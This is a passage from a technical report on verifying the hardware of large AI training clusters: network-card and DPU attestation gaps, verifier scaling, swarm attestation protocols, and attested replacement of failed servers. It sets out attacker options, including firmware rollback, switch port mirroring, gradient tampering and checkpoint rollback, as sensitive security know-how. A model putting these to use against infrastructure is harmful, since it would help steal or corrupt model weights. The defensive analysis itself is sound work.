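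The TPM's report doesn't pass through the management controller, so the verifier has to get it from the switch's operating system. A full check of one tray needs five SPDM reports and one TPM report. That comes to 54 reports for a rack, and 12,312 for the 228 racks that would hold 16,384 GPUs.

### Reading a network card's measurements

NVIDIA publishes the reference values for its network devices in the CoRIM format. According to NVIDIA's *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)*, each file contains one or more modules of expected values in a compact binary encoding and may carry a signature. The files for ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 cards and BlueField-3 DPUs are on NVIDIA's public download service.

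The ConnectX-9 network card carries traffic between servers in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Measurements* defines 51 entries in its latest version, 1.3.0, and 16 of them are in the reference file.

| Entry | Content | In the reference file? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version of this table | Yes |
| 2, 11 | Hashes of the security engine's and the card's firmware | Yes |
| 3–6 | Hashes of configurations from NVIDIA and the equipment maker | Yes |
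| 7–10 | Firmware versions and security versions | Yes |
| 12 | Hash of the hardware configuration | No |
| 13 | Hash of settings specific to one card | No |
| 14 | Debug token status | Yes, all bits zero |
| 15, 16 | Firmware hashes that also appear in the certificates | Yes |
| 17, 51 | Identifiers of the card model | Yes |
| 18 | Minimum security versions | No |
| 19–49 | Reserved | No |
| 50 | Details for a debug token, including a nonce and serial number | No |

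Let *R* be the set of entries in the reference file, *m*<sub>i</sub> the value that the card reports for entry *i*, and *r*<sub>i</sub> the value in the file. The card passes if

*m*<sub>i</sub> = *r*<sub>i</sub> for every *i* in *R*.

The verifier ignores the other 35 entries. NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements*, written for the switch tray, says the files omit anything that is unused or differs between devices. That explains the omission of entries 19–49, which are unused, and entries 13 and 50, which differ between cards.

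It doesn't obviously account for entry 12. The reference files for the ConnectX-8 and the NVLink 6 switch chip do include their hardware-configuration hashes, and NVIDIA gives no reason for the difference. Entry 18 is a more important omission. It contains the lowest security version of each piece of firmware that the card will accept. Suppose the card is running network firmware with security version *s* and will accept any signed version from *f* upwards. If

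*f* < *s*,

an attacker could reinstall older firmware with a known flaw after the card has passed. The card signs entry 18 along with everything else, so an owner can write a rule that requires *f* = *s*, even though NVIDIA provides no reference value.

The debug entry has one bit for whether a token is in use and another for whether anyone has applied one since the last reset, so a card that someone debugged and then reset could show all zeros. The switch tray's external roots of trust keep a running count of token installations, which a reset presumably does not erase.

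A verifier must read entry 1 before interpreting the others, because the same value can mean different things in different versions. In version 1.1 of NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements*, entry 14 had no function, and cards reported it with every bit set to one. Under the later definition, that value would mean every kind of debug token was in use.

Older cards have much shorter reference files. The ConnectX-7 file decoded on the IETF wiki has five values: a format version and four hashes. According to NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Manifest*, the hashes cover four stages of boot firmware. The file has no value for debug status or configuration, so a ConnectX-7 with unusual settings could still match it.

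### DPUs and fabric switches

A network card moves packets according to its firmware and the settings that the host gives it. A DPU can do much more, such as presenting remote storage to the host as if it were a local disk. In the default mode of NVIDIA's BlueField DPU, the card's own Arm processors control its network functions and the host has limited privileges, according to a copy of the manual on Manuals.plus, *NVIDIA BlueField Modes of Operation*. In this mode, all the host's network traffic passes through a virtual switch that the Arm processors control.

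The evidence from a DPU covers only part of this software. NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Measurements* lists 11 entries, of which five are in the reference files: the table's version, the model identifier, and hashes of the firmware for the security engine, the network functions and the Arm processors. The document does not describe any of the 11 as measuring the operating system that the Arm processors then load, or the virtual switch's rules. An administrator who logs in to a DPU could change where it sends packets without changing any of the firmware hashes.

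The BlueField-3 has its own management controller, which reports on two roots of trust, an internal one for the Arm and network firmware and an external one for the controller itself. The DPU regenerates its last two certificates at each boot. According to NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates*, they include firmware hashes, which a verifier can compare with the measurements. The hardware also has room for a customer's own certificates, which would help a tenant recognise its DPUs. But the management controller's Redfish interface can use only the slot that holds NVIDIA's certificates, according to NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish*.

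Fabric switches, which connect the servers to each other, can serve many customers' jobs at once. The operator has to keep administrative access to them, because no single customer can be allowed to configure a switch that others depend on.

There is less public evidence for these switches than for NVLink trays. NVIDIA's June 2026 manual for InfiniBand switches has a section on TPM attestation but none on SPDM. NVIDIA's *TPM Commands* describes how an administrator chooses which TPM registers to include, supplies a nonce and generates a signed report. The list of devices that report over SPDM in NVIDIA's *SPDM over MCTP DSP0275 1.0* does not include the company's InfiniBand or Ethernet switch chips. A verifier may therefore learn how an InfiniBand switch's operating system booted without getting a separate report from the chip that forwards the packets.

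Other manufacturers use the same standards, but equally detailed measurement tables for their training network cards and switches are hard to find. The closest example is for an AMD accelerator card, the Alveo MA35D. Xilinx's *SPDM Attestation* describes how a Cerberus security chip learns that the card has 15 measurement entries, reads the last one to identify the device, and then checks the card's firmware against CoRIM files. According to CHIPS Alliance, the firmware for Caliptra, the open-source root of trust, includes the SPDM exchange. A switch maker that adopted Caliptra would have much of the protocol already implemented, but would still have to publish reference values.

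### Astra moves control to the DPU

In January 2026, NVIDIA introduced Astra, a design for the BlueField-4 DPU in its Vera Rubin racks (NVIDIA, 2026). Cloud companies already use DPUs to control a server's connection to users and storage, but the separate network cards that carry training traffic have usually taken their settings from the host's operating system. This is a problem for cloud companies that rent out bare-metal servers, because the tenant controls that operating system.

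Astra gives the DPU a dedicated link to each ConnectX-9 card in the compute tray. The cloud company's software runs on the DPU, receives instructions through a separate management port and programs the cards with rules that they enforce in hardware. The tenant can send data through the cards but can't inspect or change their configuration. WWT, a reseller, reports that InfiniBand training traffic goes through the ConnectX-9 cards without crossing the DPU.

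This protects the operator and other customers from a malicious tenant. But it makes the DPU more dangerous to a model owner who distrusts the operator, because whoever controls the DPU can now change the settings of every training card in the tray. An intruder who took over the operator's central management software could do the same across the cluster. NVIDIA's description of Astra doesn't mention attestation, and BlueField-4 is not on the list of devices that support SPDM. A tenant could check the firmware and configuration hashes of the ConnectX-9 cards, but no published entry covers the rules that the DPU sends them later.

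As of March 2026, NVIDIA planned to ship the platform in the second half of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026). Owners can test Astra's isolation once they have the hardware, but tenants will need further documentation to attest it.

### What a bad device can do when the endpoints encrypt

A malicious switch can't compromise a training run's confidentiality or integrity if each server encrypts and authenticates its traffic inside a trusted execution environment and the switch handles only the encrypted traffic. The switch can't read the data, and the receiver rejects anything it alters. It can still drop or delay packets. Because the workers proceed in lockstep, one slow link can hold up all 16,384 GPUs, and the sabotage would be hard to distinguish from a failing cable.

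The switch can also observe the size and timing of messages, which can reveal what a chatbot is saying. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites work by Weiss and colleagues, who reconstructed 27% of an AI assistant's responses from encrypted traffic and inferred the topic of 53%. That attack relied on the assistant sending its answer piece by piece, which reveals the length of each piece.

Training traffic is much more regular, so it should reveal more about the model's design than about the text. In Llama 3's layout, each GPU held *P* ≈ 3.2 billion parameters and shared them with 127 others. If each gradient and each weight takes two bytes, a GPU sends about

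*V* = 2 × (127/128) × 2*P* ≈ 12.6 gigabytes

per step to combine the gradients and distribute the new weights. An observer who measures *V* and sees which machines communicate can work backwards to *P*, and from there to the size of the whole model. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network, may reveal somewhat more, since their message sizes can depend on the text. A developer might want to hide all of this, but it is worth far less to a thief than the weights.

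A malicious DPU that presents a disk to the server can't read or alter an encrypted checkpoint, but it can return last week's checkpoint instead of today's. The old file is genuine, so it decrypts correctly. To detect the swap, the owner has to keep the hash or version number of the latest checkpoint somewhere the DPU can't change it.

### What it can do when they don't

A switch can copy any unencrypted traffic that passes through it. Meta's network had one bottom-layer switch for every two GPU servers, and a full copy of the model occupied 16 servers. In a run that distributes updated weights over the network, one switch could therefore record up to an eighth of the model (about 51 billion parameters) in a single step, and eight well-placed switches could record all of it.

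A switch could also alter gradients on their way to the all-reduce, and every copy of the model would then apply the change. The network's checksums catch accidental errors, but a malicious device can compute a new checksum for its altered packet.

Ordinary network protocols do little to prevent forged packets. *NeVerMore* (2022) examined the RDMA protocols, which let network cards read and write remote memory directly, over both InfiniBand and Ethernet. Their packets identify the destination connection but not the source connection, so an attacker with an ordinary account on the victim's machine could set up a false connection and inject packets that the receiver couldn't distinguish from real ones. The attacker first had to obtain some details of the victim's connection, such as its packet sequence number, but a switch on the route can read them directly.

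### Whether switches must pass attestation

For ordinary fabric switches, encryption is a better defence than attestation because it protects the data even if the switch is running malicious firmware. Switches commonly let administrators copy one port's traffic to another for troubleshooting. An operator could use that function to record unencrypted gradients on a genuine switch with approved firmware. This would not change the TPM's boot measurements, so attestation based on them would not reveal the copying. A tenant who distrusts the operator therefore gains little from attesting these switches, whether or not it encrypts its traffic.

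An operator that checks its own fleet has more to gain. It trusts its administrators, at least partly, and wants to know whether an intruder has installed firmware that copies or disrupts traffic. Boot measurements address this threat, and the operator already has the accounts needed to collect them. Attesting the switches would be sensible even in a cluster that encrypts everything, because altered firmware could still stop a run that costs millions of dollars.

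Some switches have to handle plaintext. These include NVSwitch chips in H100 servers, where NVLink traffic is unencrypted, and switches that sum gradients inside the network to save time. An owner who uses either kind has to include it in the trusted computing base and attest it, along with the software that configures it.

Whether a network card must pass attestation depends on which component encrypts the data. If the CPU encrypts it inside a confidential virtual machine, the card doesn't have to pass, but the data must take the slower route through the CPU's memory. If the card itself encrypts the data, or reads plaintext directly from GPU memory, it can read and alter the data. The 16,384 cards between servers then need the same scrutiny as the GPUs, including rules for the entries missing from NVIDIA's reference files. A DPU that can reconfigure those cards needs the same scrutiny, but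 its evidence doesn't currently cover the operating system that would reconfigure them.

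## Checking thousands of machines before a job starts

After deciding which devices must pass attestation, an owner has to check them all before the first training step. NVIDIA has published a procedure for checking one server and giving it a key. Running this procedure on 2,048 servers at once requires hundreds of thousands of small checks and several outside services. Because the job is synchronous, one server that fails can hold up the other 2,047.

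### NVIDIA's key-release procedure

NVIDIA made its reference design for Confidential Containers generally available in May 2026, according to its *Reference Implementations*. The design is for running finished models, but it can give all the GPUs in an H100 or H200 server to one virtual machine, as a training run would need.

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* lists 12 steps, some of which happen only once. The model's owner signs the workload's software image, encrypts the model and writes the policy for releasing its key. The operator and the supplier of the confidential-computing software register reference values, and the operator prepares the servers. The remaining steps happen on every server. Kubernetes launches the workload in a confidential virtual machine, which sends its evidence to the broker and receives the key if the evidence passes.

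An owner who distrusts the operator should register the reference values itself. In training, the key decrypts the data and code when a run first starts, because there are no trained weights yet. If the run restarts from a checkpoint, the key decrypts the weights.

The design uses Trustee as its verifier and key broker. NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes Trustee as three services: one receives requests and releases secrets, one checks evidence, and one stores reference values. To start the cluster, Trustee has to encrypt and deliver the key 2,048 times, because each virtual machine generates its own key pair.

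### Counting the checks

An H100 server in Protected PCIe mode can supply 13 signed reports: one from the CPU, eight from the GPUs and four from the NVSwitch chips. The cluster therefore produces 26,624 reports. Switches don't appear in NVIDIA's 12 steps, so the owner's policy has to require the switch reports explicitly.

The GPU reports take the most work to check. In a sample result published by Intel (2026), each GPU's entry covers three certificate chains, one for the GPU's own report and one for each of the two files of expected measurements. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's verifier checks the revocation status of every certificate. The GPU's own chain has four certificates below the root. If the other two chains are the same length, each GPU needs 3 × 4 = 12 status queries and 12 + 3 = 15 signature checks.

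| Check | Per GPU | 16,384 GPUs | If the verifier reuses shared results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference files to fetch | 2 | 32,768 | 2 |
| Certificate-status queries | 12 | 196,608 | About 32,800 |
| Signatures to verify | 15 | 245,760 | About 49,200 |

The last column assumes that every GPU runs the same driver and firmware. All the GPUs then need the same two reference files, and their certificates differ only at the two levels specific to each device. Most of the work is therefore repeated, and a cache can remove it. The CPU and switch reports and the signatures on the status replies add to these totals.

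### How long the checks take

Few developers have published timings. In a test of *EnclaveX*, attesting one Intel confidential virtual machine with one H200 GPU averaged 1.16 seconds over 100 runs, from the start of evidence collection to the verifier's result. The verifier, Trustee, ran on the same host, with Intel's certificates already in a local cache. The test skipped the explicit check of the CPU report, because the server was a pre-production model, and ignored GPU measurements that Trustee didn't recognise. A real start would include those checks and network delay.

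Suppose each attestation occupies a verifier for *t* seconds, and *w* verifier processes share *N* attestations equally. The total time is

*T* = *Nt* / *w*.

A single process checking 2,048 servers one at a time, at 1.16 seconds each, would take about 40 minutes. If each of the 16,384 GPUs also took 1.16 seconds, one process would need 5.3 hours, and 32 processes working in parallel would need about 10 minutes. These figures probably overstate the verifier's share of the work, because the 1.16 seconds includes the time a server spends producing its evidence, which all the servers can do at once. *EnclaveX* also attests the application separately, and that check averaged 0.015 seconds, although the times varied widely.

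A 40-minute wait would waste nearly 11,000 GPU-hours, but it is only 0.03% of a 90-day run. Verifier speed therefore matters more for a run that restarts often. NVIDIA leaves it to whoever deploys the system to measure the delay. Its *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* lists the delay from attestation and key release among the benchmarks to run.

With Intel's limit of eight GPUs per request, this cluster needs at least 2,048 requests. If each tray of a GB200 rack sends its own request, 228 racks need 4,104. No single response covers the whole cluster, so the owner has to combine the results.

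### Services that must be online

| Service | What it supplies | If it is down when the job starts |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's attestation service | Results for GPU evidence | Remote verification stops |
| NVIDIA's reference-value service | Expected GPU measurements | Verification stops without a cached copy |
| NVIDIA's certificate-status service | Notice of revoked certificates | Verification stops without a valid cached reply |
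| Intel's or AMD's certificate service | Certificates for CPU evidence | Verification stops without a cached copy |
| Key broker and key store | Decryption keys | No server receives a key |
| Image registry | The workload's software | Servers can't load the workload |

In NVIDIA's design, a server gets no keys if a check can't be completed. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* requires attestation to fail if certificates or reference data are missing or out of date, and requires the workload to stop if the broker or key store is unavailable. This is the right choice for security, because otherwise an attacker could get a bad machine admitted by blocking its connection to the status service. But it also means an outage at NVIDIA can stop an owner from starting a job on its own hardware. Servers that already have their keys should be able to continue, since NVIDIA says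 attestation typically happens once, at startup.

Slow services can cause failures too. Intel warns that if NVIDIA's service takes too long, the nonce may expire before the request finishes, and recommends that clients try again. If 2,048 servers retry at the same moment, they recreate the burst of requests that caused the delay, so each server should wait for a random interval before retrying.

Rate limits are another risk. NVIDIA announced that its attestation, reference-value and certificate-status services would require an access key from 15 August 2025. Intel's June 2026 documentation still describes the key as optional for NVIDIA's attestation service, but warns that NVIDIA may throttle requests sent without one.

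A user of nvtrust, NVIDIA's open-source attestation software, complained that every workload must call NVIDIA's service and wait for the answer before it can start. The user expected this to cause delays at scale. They asked NVIDIA to document how often to refresh cached data and who should control the cache.

### Remote, local and replicated verifiers

With remote verification, a server or key broker sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA and receives a signed result. NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* ranks this method above the alternatives in its title, and Trustee uses it by default, according to the setup overview in NVIDIA's *Attestation*. The operator doesn't run the GPU check, and the owner already has to trust NVIDIA to certify its GPUs, but every start depends on NVIDIA's service.

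Local verification removes this call but still requires NVIDIA's data. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes one program that collects the evidence and checks it using NVIDIA's reference-value and certificate-status services. If this program runs on the server being checked, the key broker also needs evidence from the CPU that the program is genuine. Intel offers a safer form, in which its attestation service checks the GPU evidence itself instead of forwarding it to NVIDIA.

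A cache can cover short outages. NVIDIA's software can store certificate-status replies, and NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* gives the rule for how long. If *L* is the limit that the owner sets and *U* is the time until NVIDIA's next scheduled update, the software keeps a reply for

min(*L*, *U*).

A sample reply in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* was valid for 24 hours. An owner could therefore collect all 32,800 replies in the 24 hours before a job starts, at about one every 2.6 seconds. NVIDIA's reference-value service gives no validity period, and according to the IETF wiki, each client has to choose its own.

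Cached replies can hide a recent revocation. This matters because the GPU certificates in Intel's sample don't expire until 9999, so revocation is the only practical way for NVIDIA to withdraw one. Intel's result also records whether each status reply contained the verifier's nonce. An owner who requires the nonce to match presumably can't use cached replies.

NVIDIA sells a packaged version of this approach called Trust Outpost. According to NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation*, it runs on the customer's premises and caches reference values and certificate-status data, for large deployments and for sites without internet access. Whoever runs such a cache can't forge entries, because they are signed, but could keep serving old ones until they expire. An owner who distrusts the cluster's operator therefore shouldn't let the operator run the cache.

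Running several copies of the verifier shortens the queue and protects against the failure of one machine. If each of three copies is down 1% of the time, independently of the others, all three are down together one millionth of the time. Their failures are not independent if all three call the same NVIDIA service, so the copies also need cached data. They also need identical policies and reference values. Otherwise a server that one copy rejects could try again and reach a copy with older rules.

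Owners have to do much of this engineering themselves. NVIDIA's release of the reference design doesn't cover running Trustee with backup copies or connecting it to an external key store. *Document support for Trustee high-availability and persistency*, a ticket in Red Hat's issue tracker, is a request for documentation on running backup copies and keeping Trustee's data across restarts. Red Hat specifies that the attestation service must have outside network access to fetch certificates from Intel and AMD.

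For an owner who rents the cluster, the best arrangement is probably a few copies of Trustee outside the operator's control, with a cache that the owner refreshes shortly before each start. NVIDIA's remote service could serve as a backup.

### When every server has to pass

If each server passes independently with probability *p*, the probability that all 2,048 pass is

*p*<sup>2,048</sup>.

At *p* = 0.999 this probability is about 13%, and at 0.9999 it is about 81%. If just one server in 1,000 fails, most attempts to start a job would fail. To reach 0.9999, a server with 13 reports can fail only about one in every 130,000 reports. Operators don't appear to have published how often healthy servers fail attestation, so the value of *p* is unknown.

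Retries solve the problem if the failures are temporary, such as timeouts or expired nonces. If each attempt independently fails with probability 0.001, a server fails two attempts in a row one time in a million. The chance that all 2,048 servers pass within two attempts then rises to 99.8%.

A retry won't help a server that has the wrong firmware or a GPU outside confidential mode. For these cases the operator needs surplus servers. With *s* spares, the job can start if no more than *s* of the 2,048 + *s* servers fail, which has probability

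Σ<sub>*j*=0</sub><sup>*s*</sup> C(2,048 + *s*, *j*) (1 − *p*)<sup>*j*</sup> *p*<sup>2,048 + *s* − *j*</sup>.

| Spare servers | Chance of starting at *p* = 0.999 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13% |
| 2 | 66% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 6 | 99.5% |

Six spares add only 0.3% to the size of the cluster. Each failure removes more GPUs when the job has to use them in larger units. If each tray of a GB200 rack passes with probability 0.999, about four of the 228 racks will contain a tray that fails. A job that can use only complete racks would lose nearly 300 GPUs, although the failing trays contain about 16.

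The operator has to know how to respond to each failure. NVIDIA expects a refusal to include a reason, such as a wrong measurement or a missing certificate. A scheduler could retry after a service error but replace a server whose firmware doesn't match.

Neither remedy works if the failures have a common cause, such as a firmware update whose reference values are missing, because the spares would fail too. A rehearsal would catch this before thousands of GPUs are waiting. In one of NVIDIA's acceptance tests, the broker releases a harmless sample key to a workload that passes attestation, and an owner could run that test on the whole cluster the day before.

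NVIDIA's procedure also releases each workload's key as soon as that workload passes its check. In a cluster start, 2,040 servers could hold the key to the training data while the operator repairs the last eight. If the owner then cancels the start, the key has been in thousands of machines for no benefit. It would be safer to check every server and finalize the membership list before releasing any keys.

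The early results get older during this wait, however. If the owner accepts no result older than *A* seconds, the checks have to finish within that time, which requires

*w* > *Nt* / *A*.

If results expire after ten minutes and each GPU takes 1.16 seconds to verify, the owner needs at least 32 verifier processes. With fewer, the first results would expire before the last ones arrived, and the cluster could never start under this rule.

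### Combining the evidence

The simplest way to combine evidence is to put all 13 of a server's reports in one bundle. The verifier then handles 2,048 requests instead of 26,624 and still receives every original signature. But the resulting attestation token can be too large. NVIDIA warns that, for a virtual machine with many GPUs, it can exceed the size limit for web request headers. Turning off detailed tokens fixes this, but a key broker that relies on the token may then get less information about each device.

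**A tree of verifiers** divides the work further. Sixteen verifiers could each check 128 servers and send a signed summary to a central verifier. At 1.16 seconds per server, each would finish in about two and a half minutes, compared with 40 minutes for a single verifier. But a compromised verifier could approve 128 bad servers, so the central verifier has to attest the other 16 first. If those 16 send only summaries, the owner can't recheck the original evidence later.

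Researchers have taken this idea much further for swarms, which are large networks of small devices such as sensors. In SEDA, the first swarm attestation protocol, neighbouring devices attest each other, and each passes a combined report up a tree until one result reaches the verifier. According to *SEDAT* (2021), SEDA can check a million devices in seconds. This is plausible because devices on the same level of the tree work in parallel. If each device has two below it, a million devices need about 20 levels, and 2,048 servers need 11.

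SEDA's tree has weaknesses that would matter in a training cluster. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, notes that SEDA builds the tree before attestation and keeps its structure. A server that fails near the top could therefore cut off everything below it. According to *GrandDetAuto* (2019), SEDA also relies on trusted hardware in the devices that combine the results. An attacker who breaks that hardware in one device can presumably make it give a false report for its whole branch.

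SANA, a later protocol, lets untrusted devices combine the results. *One For All* (2025) describes how it works. The network's owner gives the verifier a signed token that contains the hashes of all acceptable software, a counter *c* and an expiry time. The owner also supplies a combined public key for all the devices. The verifier sends the token and a nonce *N* down the tree. Each device computes a hash *h* of its software and signs

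*h* ‖ *N* ‖ *c*.

Devices along the way merge these signatures, so the verifier receives only one. Healthy devices should all sign the same message. The verifier checks the merged signature against this expected message and gets a list of any messages that differ, with the keys that signed them. If three servers out of 2,048 had the wrong software, the verifier could identify all three.

*One For All* also tested SANA's security with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol or proves that none exist within a given model. Tamarin found an attack when the verifier didn't know the owner's identity in advance. A verifier must sign a nonce from the owner to get a token. An attacker could replace the nonce with a forged token, get one verifier to sign it, and pass off the signature to a second verifier as the owner's. The attacker could get false device reports signed in the same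 way and convince the second verifier that the whole network was healthy when no device had been checked.

SANA's designers confirmed that they had assumed the verifier would know the owner. Under that assumption, Tamarin proved for six different models of the merged signatures that attackers couldn't forge a result. The models contained only two or three devices, so larger networks might have flaws that the analysis missed. SANA also has no public implementation on which to test the attack.

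SANA also has practical drawbacks. *SEDAT* criticises its computationally intensive cryptography, and *PADS* (2018) adds that SANA needs all devices to stay connected during the check. Both are serious problems for battery-powered sensors but minor ones for servers in a data centre.

These protocols also differ in how much they reveal about individual devices. *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (2020) describes a measure called Quality of Swarm Attestation, which rates how much information a scheme gives the verifier. A single pass or fail result is nearly useless for starting a training job. At *p* = 0.999 the result would usually be "fail", and even if only one server was bad, the operator might need 11 more rounds to find it, testing half of the remaining candidates each time. With a count of the failures, the operator would know how many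 spares to add, but would still need a list of the failed servers to know which ones to replace.

| Method | What reaches the owner's verifier | Detail lost | Additional trust required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server bundles | Every signed report | None, unless the verifier shortens its tokens | None |
| Tree of verifiers | 16 signed summaries | Original evidence, unless the verifiers forward it | The 16 verifiers |
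| SEDA | One combined report | Each device's own evidence | Every device that combines results |
| SANA | One merged signature and a list of exceptions | Separate signatures | The owner's list of device keys |

The owner of a training cluster has little reason to give up this detail. If each report and its certificates take 10 kilobytes, all 26,624 total about 270 megabytes, roughly 2% of what one GPU in Llama 3's layout sends in a training step. SANA would also be hard to use with existing GPUs, because they sign reports in NVIDIA's format and the owner can't change them to produce signatures that merge. A tree of verifiers that forwards the complete bundles would give most of the speed and let the owner re-examine any server's evidence if that server later came under suspicion.

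## Replacing failed machines during a run: the Llama 3 figures

A cluster that passes every check at the start will still lose machines within hours. The most detailed public record of such losses comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 405B. It is now history, since Meta published it in July 2024 and developers have moved on to much larger clusters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* counts 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. Meta planned 47 of them, for work such as firmware upgrades and changes to the training data. The other 419 were unexpected, which works out at one every

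54 × 24 / 419 ≈ 3.1 hours.

| Cause of unexpected interruption | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs and their memory | 268 | 64% |
| Software | 56 | 13% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned host maintenance | 32 | 8% |
| Other server parts, such as network cards and drives | 21 | 5% |
| Unknown | 7 | 2% |

The shares are calculated from Meta's counts. Meta's text gives the GPU share as 58.7%, apparently because the percentage for its largest category, "Faulty GPU", is wrong.

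Meta doesn't give the number of machines it replaced. A restart is enough after most software bugs, so 419 replacements is an upper limit. Automation handled all but three interruptions without significant manual work, and Meta spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. The interruptions therefore took up at most 130 hours, or about 17 minutes each on average. An attested replacement has to be about as fast, and it can't require a person's approval.

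### Failure rates on larger clusters

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. It had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, compared with 3.8 unexpected interruptions for Llama 3. Faulty GPU computation, formerly the most common cause, fell to 7% of interruptions, partly because Meta was isolating faulty GPUs faster.

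For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, they estimate one failure every 18 minutes. That assumes a higher failure rate per server than either smaller job had. At the rate of the 32,000-GPU job, failures would come about every 50 minutes. A full restart at this scale takes about ten minutes, so with a failure every 18 minutes the cluster would train for only

(18 − 10) / 18 ≈ 44%

of the time. Meta's remedy is to divide the cluster into 12 replicas, each with a complete copy of the model on 8,192 GPUs. When a machine fails, only its replica goes offline for repair. In a single test on 98,000 GPUs, the other replicas stalled for about three minutes and then carried on. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that this would raise useful training time to 80%.

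ByteDance keeps spare machines ready instead. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, report up to 97% useful time over a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. The two companies' results come from different hardware and job sizes, so they don't show which method is better. *FailBench* (2026), which tests eight fault-tolerance methods on one cluster, found no earlier study that compared them under the same conditions.

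### An attested replacement, step by step

No company appears to have published a replacement procedure that includes attestation. The sequence below adds membership and key release to the steps that Meta and ByteDance describe.

1. **Isolate the failed machine.** When one GPU hangs, all the others wait, so the operator first has to find it. Meta's tool collects traces from every GPU and works out which one the rest are waiting for. In a test with about 1,500 deliberate failures, it identified the right server 97.8% of the time. Confidential mode may make this harder, because NVIDIA disables GPU profiling and restricts precise timers in that mode to prevent leaks, as Asad and Grunseid found. The diagnostic software also has to be part of the attested image, since it runs next to the model.

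2. **Withdraw its membership.** The membership service issues a new version of the list without the machine, and the key broker stops answering its requests. A server with one broken GPU has to leave as a whole, because all its GPUs belong to one confidential virtual machine.

3. **Boot and attest the spare.** The spare starts its confidential virtual machine and sends reports from its CPU, GPUs and switches. The verifier checks them and confirms that the owner's inventory includes these devices.

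4. **Release the keys.** The broker gives the spare the key to the training data. The membership service sends a new group key, which protects traffic between servers, to the spare and the 2,047 remaining servers.

5. **Rebuild the communication groups.** The GPUs set up new connections to each other. With poorly designed software this can take longer than everything else. *MegaScale* (2024) cut the time on 2,048 GPUs from 1,047 seconds to 361 by speeding up the step in which the GPUs wait for each other, and then to under 5 by making them wait less often. Meta's newer software takes 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 on 98,000. None of these figures includes setting up encryption.

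6. **Load the checkpoint.** The spare needs its part of the model, which it can get from storage or from other servers' memory. Encryption adds little here. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes a second for encrypted copies into each B200 GPU, and a GPU in Llama 3's layout holds 6.4 gigabytes of weights, so the copy would take less than a second.

7. **Resume.** The workers confirm that they have the same list version and step number, and continue. The first step is slow because the software has to prepare data and compile code. On Meta's largest cluster it could take several minutes, compared with 20 seconds for a normal step.

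Step 6 needs an extra check if the spare copies weights from other servers. The key broker isn't involved in that transfer, so each server must confirm that the spare is on the current list before sending it any weights.

Meta's replica system also uses the step number each replica reports to determine which replicas are up to date. Those with the highest number count as healthy, and the rest fetch a checkpoint from them. Meta designed this for machines that crash. A malicious replica could presumably report a falsely high number and cause the others to load any model it supplied. In an attested cluster, the membership service should itself record the step number and a hash of the latest checkpoint.

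### How much time attestation adds

NVIDIA hasn't published timings for any of this. NVIDIA's *Sizing and Performance* lists attestation, key release and restart time among the things a customer should measure. Researchers have timed some of the parts separately:

- **Booting.** In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), an ordinary virtual machine took about 6.5 seconds to boot. The published ratios imply about 18 seconds for a confidential one.
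- **Attestation.** The same researchers needed 8.3 seconds to attest the platform, whereas *EnclaveX* needed 1.16 seconds for one CPU and one GPU. The host's setup can explain much of such a difference. In *Proof of Cloud* (2025), attesting the CPU alone took 0.05 seconds on Google Cloud and 1.1 seconds on the researchers' own server.
- **Encrypted disk images.** A prototype in *Towards Trust Proof for Secure Confidential Virtual Machines* (2024), with modified firmware and an encrypted image, spent about 25 seconds longer in firmware and kernel start-up than a normal confidential virtual machine.

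In a quick case, a spare booted on demand would add 12 seconds of boot time and 1 second of attestation, or 13 seconds in all. In a slow case, an encrypted image would add another 25 seconds to the boot, and the verifier would take 66 seconds to check eight GPUs one after another at 8.3 seconds each, for a total of 12 + 25 + 66 = 103 seconds. The table shows these delays multiplied by 419 replacements.

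| When the spare is attested | Delay per replacement | Total over 54 days |
|---|---|---|
| On demand | 13–103 seconds | 1.5–12 hours |
| In advance, with a new check before it gets keys | 1–66 seconds | 8 minutes–7.7 hours |
| In advance, with keys already released | None | None |

Even 12 hours is only 0.9% of the run, although it would waste nearly 200,000 GPU-hours. Encrypting traffic between GPUs slows training far more. The real delay could exceed the slow case, because a virtual machine with eight GPUs and a training server's memory may take much longer to boot than the ones in these tests. If the physical server also has to restart, the delay is longer still. In a sample log from Lenovo Press' *Implementing NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Lenovo ThinkSystem Servers*, the host's operating system had been running for 47 seconds before the CPU was ready to start confidential virtual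 machines.

The delay matters much more on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, where adding 103 seconds to every ten-minute restart would cut useful time from 44% to 35%. With Meta's 12 replicas, 11 keep training while the spare for the other boots and passes attestation, so useful time would fall only from 80% to about 79%. The attestation delay therefore gives a developer at this scale a good reason to adopt replicas, in addition to the failures themselves.

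### Spares attested in advance or on demand

ByteDance's standby machines would need few changes to work with attestation. Each one installs its software, runs self-tests and enters a low-power sleep. Its training process stops at a fixed point in the code and polls a controller for the signal to continue. Wan and colleagues found that using these standbys made recovery up to 10.9 times faster than requeuing the whole job. In an attested cluster, the first check could take place during preparation, and the controller's wake-up signal could trigger the release of keys.

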